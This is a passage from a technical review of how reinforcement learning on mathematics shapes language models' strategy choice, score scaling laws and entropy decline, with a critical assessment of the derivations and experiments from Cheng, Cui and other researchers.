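They sampled 16 responses to each of 240 questions from Qwen3-14B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, and had another language model group the responses by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one coding question, the original model used three methods, including binary search, and the trained model used only binary search. About 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 responses. Those strategies aren't necessarily new, because a strategy that the original model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16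 responses.

The mathematical model splits a response into two decisions. The policy first picks a strategy z from a fixed library and then produces an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) · π(y | x, z).

For each prompt, only some strategies are valid. The reward is the probability of picking a valid strategy and then answering correctly. A correct answer from an invalid strategy earns no reward in the model, although a real checker would reward it. The choices of strategy and answer are both softmax functions of fixed features of the prompt, so training only changes the weights on those features. Training uses plain policy gradient with very small steps and a KL penalty whose coefficient tends to zero.

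The derivation of the scaling laws adds several assumptions:

- There is a single training prompt.
- After some time T₀, the policy has stopped improving at carrying out strategies, and only its choice of strategy still changes.
- At T₀, the policy gives all valid strategies the same probability, and likewise all invalid ones.
- Training does not affect how well the policy carries out strategies on the test prompts.
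- Every test prompt benefits from the training.

With the penalty negligible, the probability u of choosing a valid strategy on the training prompt then obeys

du/dC = k u²(1 − u)²,

where C is the time since T₀, standing in for compute, and k is a constant. This is the toy equation for plain policy gradient, rewritten for the probability instead of the log-odds.

The new part is the link to other prompts. When training changes the log-odds of choosing these strategies on the training prompt, the log-odds on a test prompt change by c times as much, where c measures how much the two prompts' features overlap. For example, if c = 0.5 and the probability of choosing these strategies starts at 50% on both prompts, raising it to 90% on the training prompt raises the odds there from 1 to 9. The odds on the test prompt then rise from 1 to 3, a probability of 75%.

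The same link can also lower performance on other tasks, because reinforcement learning makes a strategy more likely on related prompts whether or not it works there. If none of the favoured strategies is valid for a task, the policy loses the ability to do it. After training on mathematics, Qwen's score on AIME 2024 rose from 14.3% to 33.1%, but its score on ToolUse, which requires precisely formatted tool calls, fell from 30.9% to 22.7%. The last assumption excludes tasks like ToolUse from the scaling theorems.

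### Two laws from the same equation

Cheng and colleagues prove that some log-sigmoid curve approximates the benchmark score throughout the part of training where u rises from a to b. The error is of order (b − a)², so halving b − a cuts it to about a quarter. They prove the same for a log-linear curve. Shen and colleagues had already obtained the log-linear law as a tangent to the log-sigmoid law, but they did not derive either law from training.

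The order of the error is weaker evidence for these curves than it sounds. If two smooth curves have the same height and slope at one point, the gap between them grows roughly as the square of the distance from that point. Any family of curves with two adjustable constants can usually match both, so the power law that badly overestimated the ceiling of the longest run could also have an error of this order. The derivation supports the log-sigmoid and log-linear laws equally, and the two laws disagree only outside the range where the theorems apply, so a developer cannot use it to predict whether the pass rate will level off.

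The theorems also include explicit error bounds, but these could be more informative. The main text gives them as below 1% for intervals of u up to 0.30 wide. However, an appendix example with u rising from 0.65 to 0.95 has bounds of 4.9 percentage points for the log-sigmoid law and 1.75 for the log-linear one. The modelled score rises by only 5.1 points over that interval, so the first bound is nearly as large as the rise and the second is about a third of it. The true errors may be much smaller, but the proofs don't establish that.

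The derivation also does not predict the constants. Cheng and colleagues use B to describe the shape of a fitted curve and do not derive a value for it.

The theory attributes levelling off to a policy running out of invalid strategies to abandon, and it links progress on one task to progress on another through c. This mechanism could be tested, but nobody has yet measured c independently and used it to predict a curve.

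### From step 200 to step 350

Cheng and colleagues tested how well the two laws forecast scores. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems and, in a separate run, on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They fitted both laws to the scores up to step 200 and continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the GPU-hours. The scores came from five benchmarks: MATH500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, LiveCodeBench for coding, and ACPBench for planning. Scores on these benchmarks are harder to forecast than scores on held-out problems from the training collection.

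Up to step 200, the laws fit almost equally well. Averaged over the ten combinations of run and test, the log-sigmoid law explained 93.6% of the variation in scores and the log-linear law explained 92.7%.

After step 200, which law forecast better depended on the training data. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The run that included code levelled off, so the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores. The log-sigmoid law did better for that run on MATH500, AIME, ACPBench and the average of all five tests. Each training mixture had only one run, so chance could account for some of this difference. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics in both runs and less so for coding and planning, where scores fluctuated more.

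The fitted constants depended on whether compute meant GPU-hours or training steps:

| Training data and test | B, by GPU-hours | B, by steps | Ceiling, by GPU-hours | Ceiling, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, MATH500 | 0.54 | 0.76 | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics, AIME 2025 | 1.71 | 3.05 | 26.2% | 25.9% |
| Mathematics, LiveCodeBench | 0.39 | 0.53 | 100% | 100% |
| Mathematics and code, MATH500 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 90.4% | 90.9% |
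| Mathematics and code, AIME 2025 | 0.96 | 1.40 | 35.8% | 36.2% |
| Mathematics and code, LiveCodeBench | 0.59 | 1.44 | 48.5% | 38.0% |

In two cases the fitted ceiling was 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. For LiveCodeBench, that fit put the midpoint beyond a million GPU-hours, although the model scored 35.3% at step 200. Such data contain almost no information about the ceiling. In the last row, the same scores give a ceiling of 48.5% or 38.0% depending only on the unit of compute.

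These exponents are also evidence against treating B = 2 as characteristic of GRPO. Both runs used GRPO, but their exponents ranged from 0.53 to 3.05 across all five tests when training was measured in steps, as in the toy model.

### A log-sigmoid law without any training

A different derivation leads to the log-sigmoid law for a process in which no model's parameters change. For *EdgeBench* (2026), ByteDance's Seed team gave five AI agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at least 12 hours on each of 134 long tasks, such as optimizing software or proving theorems. The agents could submit work, get feedback and try again. Each agent's best score so far, averaged over all tasks, followed the log-sigmoid law with working time in place of compute and a starting score of zero (R² of at least 0.997). A fit to the first 6.5 hours predicted later scores to within one point on a 100-point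 scale.

The derivation pictures a task as a network of small achievements, each worth part of the score. Achievements that the agent has already unlocked help it unlock their neighbours. Progress therefore depends on the connections between unlocked and locked achievements. If x is the unlocked share and the network is well mixed, the number of such connections is proportional to x(1 − x), and

dx/du = β x(1 − x).

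Here u measures how far the agent has progressed into the task, and β is a constant that becomes the exponent of the law. The solution is an ordinary sigmoid in u, and the Seed team gets a log-sigmoid by setting u equal to the logarithm of time. They reason that each further level of difficulty may open up several times as much material to search, so equal steps in difficulty take longer and longer. This is a plausible assumption about the tasks, but the law depends on it. If u were time itself, the odds of x would grow exponentially instead of as a power of time.

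One experiment supports the idea that earlier achievements help with later ones. On 17 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 43.0 when it worked for 12 hours without a break, compared with 36.1 when it made six fresh two-hour attempts and kept the best.

The shape of the average curve is weaker support for the mechanism. Individual tasks showed long plateaus and sudden jumps, and the fit became precise only as the team averaged over more tasks. If every task jumped instantly from zero to full marks, and the times of those jumps were suitably spread on a logarithmic scale, the average would follow the same S-curve even without a network. Three other S-curves also fitted nearly as well, with typical errors between 0.398 and 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for the log-sigmoid and 0.717 for a straight line in log time. The Seed team prefers the log-sigmoid partly because of the mechanism, so the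 fit isn't independent evidence for that mechanism.

The strategy-selection and network-exploration accounts have almost nothing in common except that, in both, progress requires something to build on and room to improve. They still produce similar curves, so a good log-sigmoid fit to a training run is poor evidence for either account.

### Why entropy falls

The theory of entropy loss is better supported, because its central formula follows from the definition of a softmax policy. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* presents the formula with a proof that Cui and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Liu.

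A softmax policy gives each possible action a, such as a token, a raw score z(a) called a logit, and sets its probability π(a) in proportion to exp(z(a)). Suppose an update changes the logits by small amounts Δz(a). The entropy is H = −Σ π log π, and since the changes in probability must add up to zero,

ΔH ≈ −Σ Δπ(a) · log π(a).

For a softmax, raising a logit by more than the average raises the probability in proportion:

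Δπ(a) ≈ π(a) · (Δz(a) − average of Δz).

Substituting this into the previous line gives

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz),

where the covariance runs over actions drawn from the policy. Entropy falls when the update favours actions that were already likely. *Cyclical Entropy Eruption* (2026) derives the same result in continuous time and uses it in the other direction, since a negative covariance makes entropy rise.

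The remaining step is to say what training does to the logits. Under natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the policy, the change in a logit is the learning rate η times the advantage A:

ΔH ≈ −η Cov(log π, A).

Under plain policy gradient, A is replaced by π · A.

Suppose a policy gives one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time. If the common answer is correct, the advantages are 0.2 and −0.8, the covariance between log-probability and advantage is 0.22, and a small update with η = 0.1 lowers entropy by about 0.022 nats. If the rare answer is correct, the same update raises entropy by about 0.022 nats. Entropy therefore falls over a run if the policy's most likely responses are usually correct. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was larger for easier prompts, where the model is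 more often correct.

The extra factor of π in plain policy gradient also reduces variety among correct responses. If two correct solutions have probabilities of 60% and 30%, the likelier one is reinforced twice as strongly, although the checker gives both the same score. Rad and colleagues proved for their version of GRPO that the correct solution with the highest initial probability eventually displaces the others. This is consistent with the drop in the number of strategies that Cheng and colleagues counted.

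### How well the covariance formula predicts

Cui and colleagues checked the plain policy-gradient version in a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as one action. The covariance and the step-by-step fall in entropy were both large early in the run and then settled at a lower level. Cui and colleagues describe the match as exact in the abstract, but in the body they claim only that the two curves behave very similarly.

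Later tests of the covariance estimate gave conflicting results. Yu and colleagues found that it got the direction of the entropy change right in 42 of 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from 11 runs, with a median error of 12.7% in the size of the change. But *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found only weak correlations between the covariance and the change in entropy from one step to the next. It suggests this is because the theory assumes simple gradient descent, while real runs use other optimizers. The time scale may also matter, because single steps are noisy and differences between checkpoints average over many of them.

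*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* derives a separate formula for each token, objecting that the estimate of Cui and colleagues treats entropy as uniform across the prompts in a batch. Chen and colleagues identify a clearer failure of that estimate, whose derivation leaves out clipping. With coin-flip rewards, advantages are unrelated to probabilities, so the estimate predicts constant entropy, but clipping changed the entropy in the runs described earlier.

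The link between entropy and the change in logits is close to a mathematical identity for small updates. The link between logits and advantages depends on the optimizer, the clipping rule and the assumption that each action has its own adjustable logit, which doesn't hold in a real network because all the logits share parameters. The formula is most reliable for explaining the direction of a change. For example, the rare tokens that Clip-Higher restores to the update have an average covariance of about −0.03, so reinforcing them should raise entropy, and entropy does rise.

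### The missing step to the reward–entropy curve

None of this yields R = −a exp(H) + b. The covariance formula gives the change in entropy, and the curve also needs the change in reward. For natural policy gradient and a pass-or-fail checker, the pass rate on a training prompt rises by η times the variance of the reward. Dividing one change by the other gives

ΔR/ΔH = −Var(A) / Cov(log π, A).

On the fitted curve, the same ratio is −a exp(H). The two agree only if

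Cov(log π, A) / Var(A) = exp(−H)/a.

With a pass-or-fail checker, the left side is the gap between the average log-probability of correct responses and that of wrong ones. With the invented value a = 0.365 used earlier, this gap would have to be 1.5 nats when H = 0.6 and grow to 2.7 nats as H falls to zero.

The covariance formula does not force the gap to behave this way. If a prompt has only one correct and one wrong answer, the gap equals the log-odds ℓ, which grows without limit. If it has one correct answer and very many equally likely wrong ones, the gap hardly changes for most of training, and the plot of reward against entropy is nearly a straight line. The formula holds in both cases, so the shape of the curve must come from how the policy spreads its probability over responses.

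In the 19-run comparison described earlier, GRPO narrowed the gap in probability between correct and wrong responses, whereas the exponential curve requires a growing gap. This is only indirect evidence against the curve, because GRPO is not natural policy gradient and the comparison measured the gap in probabilities, while the equation uses the gap in log probabilities.

Cui and colleagues measured entropy on training prompts and accuracy on separate tests, so a derivation would also have to relate entropy on one set of problems to accuracy on the other. They do not offer a derivation, and the later survey *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* still presents a and b as constants to fit to the data.
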